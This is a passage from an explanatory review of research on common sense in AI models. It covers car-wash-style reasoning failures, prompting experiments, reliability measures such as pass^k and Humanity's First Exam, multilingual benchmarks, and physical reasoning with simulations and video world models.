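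Such answers were common. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early but went ahead in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and retested them, either by pointing out the problem or by asking about the relevant fact without the surrounding story. Each approach turned more than 90% of the failures into correct refusals in all four models. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the task's framing suppresses it.

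The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. The follow-up covered only cases in which the model had already noticed that something was wrong, so it is not surprising that the model knew the fact. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on answers in which the model raised no objection, where missing knowledge is more likely. Pointing out the problem also reveals much of the answer, so asking for the fact alone gives more informative results.

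In Jo's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given no special instructions, recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The question was leading, but it did not state that the car had to be there. Wunderlich had concluded that the right answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those models, so the conclusion was wrong for at least that one.

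Supplying some of the missing facts in advance helped less. Jo gave the model a profile of a user at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, which answers the objection that the car might be elsewhere. The model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. It had the car's location and, judging by its corrections, information about what a car wash requires, but it usually did not combine them.

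### Can better instructions fix the problem?

If a model has the knowledge and does not use it, instructions that add no facts should help. Jo tried STAR, a method from job interviews, which asks the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. This raised the success rate from 0 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task in terms of the car, for example as getting the car to the car wash, in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Adding the user profile raised the result to 19 out of 20.

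The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials when the STAR method was the main instruction. When Jo put the same method inside an interview-coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

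Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and reached the right conclusion, driving, only after working through the four steps.

These studies are very small, covering one question, two models from the same family and a single long prompt. With 20 trials, an observed success rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many ways. For example, it included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words, so the order of reasoning may not have been the only cause.

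Jo also did not include any questions to which the right answer was walking, so the instructions may simply have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues found that this kind of side effect does occur. They tested three general instructions on four models using the paired questions in CORE-100. Selectivity improved reliably in only one of the 12 combinations, when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps, and the gain was only 0.04.

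On the broader benchmark, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success raised the share of questions it got right every time from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, the same instruction increased by 5 percentage points how often the model acted on conditions that did not apply, and had almost no benefit where they did apply.

The results for SaliTrap have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that three short instructions to check whether a task is possible substantially improved both tested models' scores. The most open-ended instruction helped most, and the one requiring a formal verdict on feasibility helped least. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark cannot show whether the instructions also made the models reject possible tasks.

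Instructions therefore provide some evidence that models have unused knowledge, but so far they are an unreliable way to make models use it. Part of the difficulty is that a good adviser must both look for hidden conditions and recognise when there are none.

### Mistakes beyond the car wash

The 100 brainteasers in *BrainBench* show how widely such mistakes occur. They fall into 20 categories of five questions, each with its own tempting wrong answer. In one question, the choice is between googling the solution to a lost internet connection and calling the provider. In another, it is between walking and sailing to a dock where a boat is due for repair.

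Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, had the best score of 80.3%. Results varied greatly between categories. The eight models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, which often appear in textbooks and puzzles, but only 40% when an object had to be present. Extended thinking raised the scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points overall, with very uneven effects:

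| What the question tests | Average of eight models | Effect of thinking on GPT-5.4, in points | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object has to be present | 40% | +13 | −7 |
| What an observer can see from a given place | 40% | −7 | +7 |
| The scope of words such as "exactly" | 50% | +13 | −20 |
| Stereotyped assumptions about unstated details | 52% | 0 | +20 |
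| Hints, indirect requests and sarcasm | 57% | +27 | +33 |
| Noticing an answer that the question already gives | 59% | +20 | +20 |
| Common misconceptions about physics | 73% | −27 | 0 |

*BrainBench* explains the declines as overthinking, in which a model reasons its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. The samples are too small to establish this. According to the paper's text, each model answered every question ten times, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. If so, each model gave 15 answers per category, and a single answer changes the score by almost seven points. The largest decline, 27 points, amounts to four answers. Only two categories show gains of 20 points or more in both models: hints and sarcasm, and questions that already contain their answer.

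The questions also have no human baseline, and more than a quarter of the people in Opper's test got the car wash question wrong. A score of 80% therefore cannot show how far a model is behind people.

The paper argues from the kinds of mistakes models make that they fail to activate knowledge they already have. This is plausible, but the study did not separately test whether the models had that knowledge. They almost certainly have some of it, such as the fact that searching the web requires an internet connection. It is less clear that they have what they need to answer the questions about what an observer can see, which may require spatial reasoning that models have not learned to do well.

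### When a model follows the wrong rules

So far the competing influence has been a habit, such as walking short distances, but training in formal reasoning may create another influence. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* compares four reasoning models with three ordinary language models prompted to reason step by step. The test has 200 short inferences in ten patterns. On some, ordinary people's judgments would differ from textbook logic.

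For example, someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" concludes that cake is allowed. The standard logic of permission does not support this, because it takes the sentence to mean only that at least one of the two is allowed. The table shows how often the models agreed with the everyday judgement:

| Inference | Everyday judgement | Textbook logic | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
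| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | Reject | Reject | 100% | 90% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Accept | Reject | 36% | 80% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Accept | Reject | 2.5% | 42% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Reject | Accept | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Reject | Accept | 1.3% | 40% |

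The reasoning models did not simply lack the everyday interpretation. When the researchers told them to consider what people would naturally infer, their average agreement with everyday judgement on the disputed patterns rose from 21% to 63%, though the two GPT-OSS models reached only about half. Instructions to follow formal logic worked much better, producing at least 92% agreement with the textbook answer in all four reasoning models.

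The original question asked whether one statement "follows from" another, which a reader could reasonably take as a request for formal logic, so the low scores may partly reflect a different understanding of the task. The everyday labels also came from the research literature and from annotators trained in logic, not from a survey of ordinary people. The study still shows that a model can follow a textbook rule by default even when it is able to use an everyday pattern of inference.

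*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) looks at more ordinary knowledge, about who is likely to do what. In "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters", either person could grammatically have run away, but the model is more likely to have. Karakaş wrote 40 Turkish sentences with the same kind of ambiguity. In half of them, real-world plausibility favoured the first reading (in the English example, that the bodyguard ran), and in the other half it favoured the second.

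The 86 Turkish speakers in the experiment chose the bodyguard type of reading 65.2% of the time when it was the more plausible reading and 26.3% when it was not, a shift of 38.9 points. The shifts for three language models were 0, +10 and −20 points, the last in the wrong direction.

Karakaş suggests that models may store such knowledge but apply it unreliably when they also have to work out a sentence's structure. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not test whether the models knew which events were plausible. One of the models was a Turkish version of the old GPT-2 design and another had only 1.5 billion parameters, so these two may well have lacked the knowledge. Karakaş tested the largest model, from the Qwen3 family, on only 20 of the sentences. Stronger models of Turkish were available, but Karakaş could not run them for the study.

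### Weighing the two explanations

Models' mistakes involving very familiar facts are better explained by a failure to use knowledge than by a lack of it. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its answer almost every time it was asked a question that added no facts. The experiments that changed only a few words also support this explanation, because models applied correct knowledge about heavy furniture to objects that are easy to carry.

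Missing knowledge may still explain many other mistakes. These studies focus on things that almost everyone knows, and Li and colleagues excluded conditions that people were unsure about. For example, they dropped a question about passport appointments at a post office because the rules were not common knowledge. The results therefore provide little evidence about rarely mentioned facts, which a model may not have seen often enough to learn.

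They also provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra Pro, which passed the human baseline on SimpleBench in September. The stronger models that Li and colleagues tested in July already made few mistakes like those on the car wash question. Some may have learned from the publicity around the question, but this cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten in Opper's test. Opper published its results four days after the original Mastodon post, too soon for the model to have trained on it.

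The answer also depends on the definition of common sense. A model that can explain why a car wash needs a car but still recommends walking has that piece of commonsense knowledge by Davis's definition, though it falls short by Brachman and Levesque's. Choi's doubts about separating knowledge from reasoning also apply, since a model may learn a fact well enough to explain it but not well enough to act on it.

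If so, adding more statements about car washes to a knowledge base or a training collection would probably help little. Training on matched pairs of questions could be more useful, because a model would lose points both for ignoring a condition and for applying it where it does not hold. Li and colleagues used such pairs only to test models, so whether training on them would help is still unknown.

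## How reliable are models on easy questions and rare cases?

Some models in Opper's car wash test answered the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. How much this matters depends on what common sense requires. On one view, a model that gets everyday questions right 97% of the time has plenty of common sense, since people make mistakes too. On a stricter view, common sense means almost never failing on the obvious, just as a driver who stops at only 97% of red lights is not sensible. Inconsistency also creates a practical problem, because users who can't predict which easy questions a model will get wrong have to check every answer.

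### Counting repeated tries

Researchers use two measures when a model tries the same question several times. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

A model that is right 97% of the time has more than a 99.9999% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4), but only an 89% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). Its chance of getting 16 in a row right is 61%. To raise that to 99%, it could make only about one mistake in 1,600 answers.

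Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test each attempt, because only one needs to succeed. If an agent is left to work alone, every step needs to succeed, so pass^k is closer to what matters.

An average score can overstate a model's reliability. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* that the average pass rate on programming tasks overstated what models could solve without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for middling systems, probably because systems that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail have less room to vary.

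The more generous measure also rewards guessing. A model that has narrowed the number of mugs in a picture to three possibilities and picks one at random each time has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection to using pass@k with many tries on questions that have short, fixed answers. It proposes instead counting the questions that a model gets right in at least a chosen share of its tries.

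The table compares two imaginary models, each of which is right 90% of the time on average:

| | Always right on 90 questions, always wrong on 10 | Right nine times in ten on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| Questions it gets right at least 95% of the time | 90 | 0 |

Users of the first model could learn which questions to avoid. Users of the second could not, but they could ask each question several times and take the most common answer.

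### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the strict measure to elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, which they released in November 2026. They started from social media posts that showed leading models making silly mistakes, and grouped 500 pilot questions under 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill.

Each seed task had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and be easy for people without special knowledge. At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. In one published example, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

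These requirements were met by 321 seeds, and the finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, for 16 right answers in total.

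Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times, so they had to estimate the chance that a model would answer correctly four times out of four. The usual estimate is the share of possible sets of four tries, chosen from the six, that contain no mistake. If a model is right in five of the six tries, only 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no mistake, so it scores one third on that prompt. The published scores fit this method. The best score, 92.4%, does not match a whole number of families out of 136, so it must be an average of estimated chances.

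The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96 to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Faisal reports family scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

The top five models all scored 100% when they had to solve each family only once. This suggests that they are inconsistent rather than completely unable to solve the problems, but a model can sometimes succeed once by guessing, especially when the answer is a small number.

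### Scattered or concentrated mistakes

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were heavily clustered within families. If each answer had independently had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would have got all 16 right in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%.

The model's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. Sixteen answers for each of 136 families make 2,176 answers, of which about 48 would be wrong. If those mistakes were scattered at random, about 41 families would contain at least one, but the model failed only about 10. That is nearly five mistakes per failed family. The model answered each version of a question only four times, so in at least some families it must have made mistakes on more than one version.

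The model is very dependable on the great majority of these families. On the others, users who ask again or reword the question are less likely to expose the mistake than they would be if errors were random. Similarly, most of the models in the car wash results were wrong every time.

Faulty answer keys probably explain few of these concentrated mistakes, because at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, according to Faisal.

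### How much of the exam tests common sense?

Only 4 of the 136 families test what Kelly and colleagues classify as commonsense and physical reasoning, which covers basic physics, gravity and the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. Two more test cause and effect, while 13 test whether a model can follow strict instructions, such as rules about format.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families in the exam include images and 57 are text only. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These errors do not necessarily show a lack of commonsense knowledge, since a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still be able to explain what mugs are for and what happens if someone drops one.

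The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of how reliable the models' common sense is. Even a separate score for the four commonsense families would mean little, because failing one family would lower it by 25 points.

Every seed was a question that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the error rates are probably higher than on a random sample of easy questions. Four of the five models used to choose seeds came from Google or Anthropic, which may have made the exam slightly harder for those companies' newer models than for OpenAI's.

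Rankings from other tests do not carry over well either. On the text-only SimpleBench, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored almost the same in September 2026. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly 19 points apart on the family measure. Differences in vision or consistency could explain much of that gap.

### Everyday sentences in four languages

An average can also hide poor results in rare cases. If rare cases make up 5% of the total, a model that is right 99% of the time in common cases and only 59% of the time in rare ones still averages 97%. The long-tail argument therefore matters for reliability, and researchers need to test rare cases separately.

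*Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* tests models in several languages, including less widely used ones. Its benchmark, MULTICOM, requires a model to write a sensible sentence containing three given words. Given "dog", "ball" and "park", for example, a model could write that a dog chased a ball in the park, but should not write that a ball chased a dog. The test has 969 sets of words, each in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian, a variety of Catalan.

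Each set comes with a sensible reference sentence and a fluent but nonsensical one. The researchers measured how similar a model's sentence was to each, and took a larger difference in favour of the sensible sentence as a sign of better common sense. The table gives these differences for one of the stronger models, the instruction-trained version of LLaMA-3.2-3B, on three of the four measures they used:

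| What the measure compares | English | Spanish | Dutch | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole sentence | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| Meaning of individual words in context | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Grammatical links between words | 0.193 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.139 |

English comes first on two of the three measures, but Dutch is close behind on one of those and leads on the third. Spanish comes last on all three, although people later judged the model's Spanish second best. The measuring tools may be part of the problem, since developers build and test most such tools on English.

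The human judgements are stronger evidence that the model did better in English. Three people per language rated 20 of its sentences from 1 to 5, and English scored clearly highest. Spanish was second, with Dutch and Valencian about equal. At least two of the three raters gave the same score for 75 to 95% of sentences, depending on the language. Random scoring would produce such a match on 52% of sentences, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Catalan speakers rated the Valencian sentences because the researchers could not find Valencian speakers on the recruitment website.

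The imbalance seems to depend partly on training. When two other language models scored the sentences, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma tended to do better in English, while EuroLLM and Salamandra, which were trained on more text in other European languages, performed more evenly across languages. Adding a few sentences of background had mixed effects but tended to help more in Valencian and Dutch than in English and Spanish.

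All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. MULTICOM also tests languages more than cultures. Its developers machine-translated a Spanish collection into the other languages, so the Dutch items describe the same situations as the Spanish ones. A model could do equally well in all four languages and still misjudge what is normal in the Netherlands.

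### Sudden events and long consequences

Rare situations within a single language also test coverage. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow the consequences of an event over several steps, including when something unusual interferes. In one example, a person with a calcium deficiency plays basketball and may not get the usual benefits of exercise.

They had GPT-4o mini write chains of five events, in which each event leads to the next. They then altered the chains in various ways and had the model turn them into questions with several possible answers. The main set has 500 questions of each of five types:

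| Type | What a model has to work out | GPT-4o | Range for 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The long-term result of an event | 80.6% | 68–84% |
| Decision | Which steps would prevent a bad result | 66.4% | 12–68% |
| Transition | The real result, when a tempting alternative comes from a chain that drifts off course | 48.4% | 36–50% |
| Intervention | The result after a sudden event | 32.2% | 24–34% |
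| Counterfactual | What would have happened if a past event had been different | 68.8% | 47–73% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models could follow a straightforward chain but struggled when a sudden event changed its course. The low intervention scores fit this explanation, but they are suspiciously similar. GPT-4o scored only eight points higher than a model with 1 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters did best. If the questions measured an ability that improves with scale, the differences should probably be larger.

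One reason may be that some of the answers marked correct are doubtful. A language model wrote the chains of causes behind the questions, and the researchers treated the outcome it rated most likely as correct, though several outcomes may be reasonable after a sudden event. People scored 92% on the main set, which suggests that most answers were at least defensible. But they could see the chains and the models could not, so their score is a check on the questions' quality rather than a fair human baseline.

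A harder set of 1,254 questions comes from detective stories. In its intervention questions, the model is given the key clue and has to name the criminal. GPT-4o scored 56.1% on these, much better than on sudden events in the main set. Xiong and colleagues suspect that some of the stories were in the models' training data, which would make the criminals easier to name.

Reasoning training had mixed effects. Open-O1, a reasoning model built from LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored higher than the original on the detective questions (61.8% against 53.6%) but lower on the main set (50.3% against 58.0%). Longer answers did not reliably help either.

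Training two small models on 8,386 similar questions raised their scores substantially on the main set but much less on the detective questions. The models may have become better at reasoning about consequences, but they may also have learned how GPT-4o mini tends to construct its answers.

These results are for 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. They are good evidence that success on simple everyday questions did not extend to unusual ones at the time, but they cannot show how large the gap is for models that have since matched people on SimpleBench.

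### Comparing models with fallible people

One objection to the stricter standard is that people would fail it too. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, which implies about a quarter as many mistakes. If the human average covers only the seeds in the final exam, then for more than a third of those seeds, one of the four raters gave a wrong answer. People made errors even more often on the car wash question (28.5%) and on SimpleBench (about 16%).

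The 90.8% is for single attempts, so it is not comparable with the models' family scores. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because people's mistakes also tend to concentrate on questions they find confusing.

People make mistakes too, so we shouldn't require a machine to be perfect before crediting it with common sense, but human and machine mistakes are not equally easy to manage. Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that most raters answered correctly, so a second or third person could usually have corrected one rater's mistake. Asking one model repeatedly provides less protection when its mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. A company that uses the same model for thousands of tasks may also repeat the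 same mistake in all of them.

There is also evidence that the gap is closing. At least one leading or smaller model failed each seed in May or June, and by November the best model was right on nearly 98% of single tries. This is only a rough sign of progress, because the earlier models may have failed a seed just once in four tries. The sharp fall in harmful mistakes on Styles and Miller's office tasks is better evidence, because it comes from comparing older and newer models on largely the same tasks.

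Even small improvements in accuracy can make models much more reliable on long tasks. If mistakes were independent, raising accuracy from 97% to 99% would raise the chance of 16 correct answers in a row from 61% to 85%. The benefit would be smaller if the remaining mistakes were concentrated in a few types of question. Developers would then gain more from finding and fixing those weaknesses than from raising average accuracy.

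## Can common sense about the physical world be learned from text and video?

Leading models now do about as well as people on some written tests of everyday reasoning, but their errors in Humanity's First Exam showed that they have more trouble with pictures. Much of common sense involves judgments about things people see and handle, such as whether a shelf will hold or a sofa will fit through a door, and researchers disagree about how a machine could learn to make them.

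One view is that text already contains enough information, because a model has to learn about the physical world to predict text well. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *World Models*, a survey of the field. In their view, language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work with fragments of words, while the world is continuous and far more detailed. They connect this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines manage chess and language more easily than the perception and movement that animals evolved over a very long time.

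Other researchers expect video to supply what text leaves out. A clip of a glass sliding off a tray includes many details that nobody would write down. A system that learned to predict such clips might acquire a world model, an internal representation of how a situation will unfold that it could use to predict or plan. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, it started a debate about whether such systems have world models.

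Sceptics think watching is not enough. Some want machines to represent objects and their properties explicitly, and others think a machine must act in the world and learn from the results.

### What people infer from a scene

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the inferences people make when they look at a scene. Its benchmark has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a video. In one, the model sees two parked cars and must judge whether another vehicle would fit between them, with nothing in the picture to give the scale. In another, someone runs after a bus and then stops, and the model must explain why.

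Models give free-text answers. An answer passes only if it includes every point required for the task, and most tasks require just one. Claude Opus 5 marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer written by a person. Models from OpenAI and Google marked a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude more than 95% of the time.

| | Time and cause | Objects and space | Social understanding | Patterns and context | All tasks |
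|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.2% | 45.8% | 36.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 55.6% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.3% | 41.1% | 34.2% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

Twenty people took part, and the published counts imply one human answer per task. The margin of error is therefore roughly two points, much smaller than the gap of almost 40. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer to every task and dropped 85% of the tasks that people wrote. But they removed tasks for being ambiguous or too easy to answer just by looking closely, and nothing in the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe favoured tasks that models fail. The gap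 is therefore more informative than low scores on benchmarks built from models' mistakes.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly above the human baseline on the text-only SimpleBench, but it got less than half the human score here. The formats differ, since SimpleBench is multiple-choice, but such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the view that physical common sense can be learned from text alone.

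Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size, the direction it faced or a person's role. In 41%, it failed to infer something hidden or unstated, and in only 5% it drew a bad conclusion from the right facts. A model may wrongly predict that a van will fit into a gap because it misjudged the widths, even if it can correctly state that wide things do not fit into narrow spaces. Giving the model more everyday facts would not prevent mistakes of this kind.

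Models can correct some of their errors by looking more closely. On 388 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues let models work as agents that could use software tools to examine the material repeatedly. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 59.3%. However, zooming in on a flat image does not reveal how far away things are. Mistakes about depth, in which a model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are lined up in space, hardly changed in number (102 before and 101 after).

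Scores are rising quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while OpenAI's Sol rose from 31.2% in version 6 to 46.6% in version 6.1. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model, so the best systems of December 2026 may already do better than 53.6%.

### When simulation helps

Another way to give a machine physical common sense is to build in a physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, Davis and Marcus argue that this would cover only a small part of the physical reasoning people can do.

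A simulation starts from a detailed description of a situation, uses physical laws to calculate the situation a moment later, and repeats this until something ends the process. For a falling ball, with velocity measured upwards and g standing for the acceleration due to gravity, each step is:

```
new height   = height + time step × velocity
new velocity = velocity − time step × g
```

Suppose the ball starts at rest one metre up, the time step is 0.1 seconds and g is rounded to 10 metres per second squared. The calculated height is still 1.0 metres after the first step, then 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, so the ball lands after 0.5 seconds, compared with an exact answer of about 0.45. Shorter steps are more accurate but require more calculation. If the steps are too long, the program can also miss events. For example, when one compact disc falls a metre onto another, a simulation with steps longer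 than a third of a millisecond may show the first disc passing straight through the second.

According to Davis and Marcus, simulation works best when the task is to predict what will happen, the information is complete, there is a good theory of the materials involved, and the sizes and times do not vary too widely. One of their examples is predicting whether any water will get out of a closed, half-full canteen carried by a cyclist on a bumpy road. The scale is ordinary, but the cyclist doesn't know the exact shape of the canteen or the size of the next bump, and splashing water is hard to model. A simulation would also produce a precise path for the water, which is of no interest. The rule that things in a closed container stay there is enough to answer the question, as it was for the shaken can of sand.

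The rule also works when simulation is impossible. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked, its owner can be sure that the shirt is still inside without knowing what happened on the way.

The usual reply is that a program can allow for missing information by running many simulations with different guesses:

```
probability of a spill ≈ number of simulations with a spill
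                         ÷ number of simulations
```

Simulating many versions of a scene works well for a tower of blocks whose positions are slightly uncertain, because a program can easily generate many similar towers. It works badly for an eel in a closed tank, because the program would first have to guess how eels swim. It can also miss rare but serious outcomes. If someone stands under a tool balanced on the edge of a scaffold, and the tool misses them in every simulated fall, the program will wrongly conclude that they are safe.

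The case for rules is weaker when the container is open. Whether coffee spills from an open cup depends on how full it is and how fast the person carrying it walks, and a rule about closed containers doesn't apply. A rough simulation, or experience of carrying coffee, would be more useful. Davis and Marcus accept that simulation is sometimes the right tool, so this example is consistent with their view, but it shows that a machine would need a way to choose between methods.

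Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue developed the logical alternative in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*. They start with a story in which Wendy traps a beetle in a cup with her hand, carries it outside and dumps it on the lawn. Readers can follow the story without knowing the cup's exact shape, even if they are unsure what a beetle is. The theory relies on general principles, such as that matter moves continuously and that objects cannot pass through one another. An automated theorem prover checked five sample inferences from it. In *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, Zeng and Davis (2022) present a program that reasons this way about loading, sealing, carrying and dumping containers. They describe its domain as a toy world, so it has the logical approach's usual weakness, a lack of coverage.

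People appear to reason about the physical world both by simulating it and by other means. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes two experiments. The first used two glasses of equal height, one wide and one narrow, filled to the same level. When asked which glass has to tilt further before it pours, 19 of 20 people who did not picture the glasses got it wrong, while those who imagined tilting them did much better. In the second, people watched a bouncing ball and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. Their guesses mostly matched a simulation with some random error. But when the layout meant that the ball had to reach one target before the other, people realised this much sooner than the simulation predicted.

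### How a video world model learns

A model that learns from video avoids one of these difficulties, because nobody has to give it a full description of the scene or a theory of liquids. In the general form that Zidan and colleagues set out, a world model learns to make this prediction:

```
current state + action  →  next state + next observation
```

The state is whatever the model needs to keep track of to predict well. A camera seldom shows all of it, so the model has to infer the rest from what the camera has shown so far. Many video generators take no action as input. They continue a scene from its first frame, often guided by a written description.

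Developers commonly train these generators by adding random noise to real clips. The network receives the noisy clip and the clean first frame and predicts the original clip. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. After training on many clips, it can produce a new video from a single picture and pure noise. Nobody labels the objects or marks which ones have enough support. Developers hope the network will learn to identify both because doing so improves its predictions.

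This is the argument for learning common sense from text, applied to images, and it has a similar weakness. Whether a box falls off a table may depend on a few millimetres at its edge, which affect very few pixels in the first frame. A network can learn to draw convincing tables, boxes and falls without accounting for those millimetres.

### Nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, looked for this failure using 300 pairs of almost identical pictures they made, in which a small difference reverses the outcome. In one pair, a box rests just short of the point where it would tip off a table in the first picture and just past it in the second. Half of the pairs come from a physics simulator. The rest show realistic everyday scenes, mostly edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

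Eleven video models continued each picture, and two other AI models judged which outcome each video showed. A video model solved a pair only if it got both pictures right. Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs, and a model that always showed the same outcome would solve none.

The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Taken together, the models gave both pictures the same ending in 72% of realistic pairs and 89% of simulated ones, which guarantees a mistake. Scores below chance therefore do not mean that the models had physics backwards.

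A further test moved the object by equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. A model that predicted the outcomes correctly would change its prediction only at that step. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words instead of making a video, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of the others. For every video model, the difference between the two rates was at most seven percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

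Luo and colleagues then investigated where the video models go wrong:

| System | Realistic pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Best video model | 31.3% |
| Best video model, told the outcome in advance | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, writing code to measure the picture | 93.3% |

The picture therefore contains the necessary information. The video model can usually draw the right ending once told what it is, but its main difficulty is working that out. Adding a physics engine to the system that measured the picture changed only 4 of 761 predictions. This fits Davis and Marcus's view that a simple rule often makes simulation unnecessary, although these tasks are well suited to rules because one measurement decides each outcome.

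The results are strong evidence against relying on current video generators for physical predictions, but weaker evidence against learning from text and video together, since Gemini 4 Argon learned from words and images and did far better. The main comparison is with other programs, not with people, who might also misjudge some of the closest cases.

### What happens while the camera looks away

A person who turns away from a cat as it jumps onto a bed expects to find it on the bed a moment later. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether events in videos generated by AI models also continue while they are out of view. They collected 9,600 videos from 23 models. In each video, an event begins and the camera is supposed to turn away and come back.

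In most of the videos the test never took place, because the camera did not turn far enough or the object did not return clearly. Only 2,073 videos could be scored. For these, a vision-language model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the object's condition matched the event:

| Model | Object left and returned clearly | Score while visible | Score after return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
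| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ReCamMaster | 58.5% | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Wan2.6 | 12.7% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
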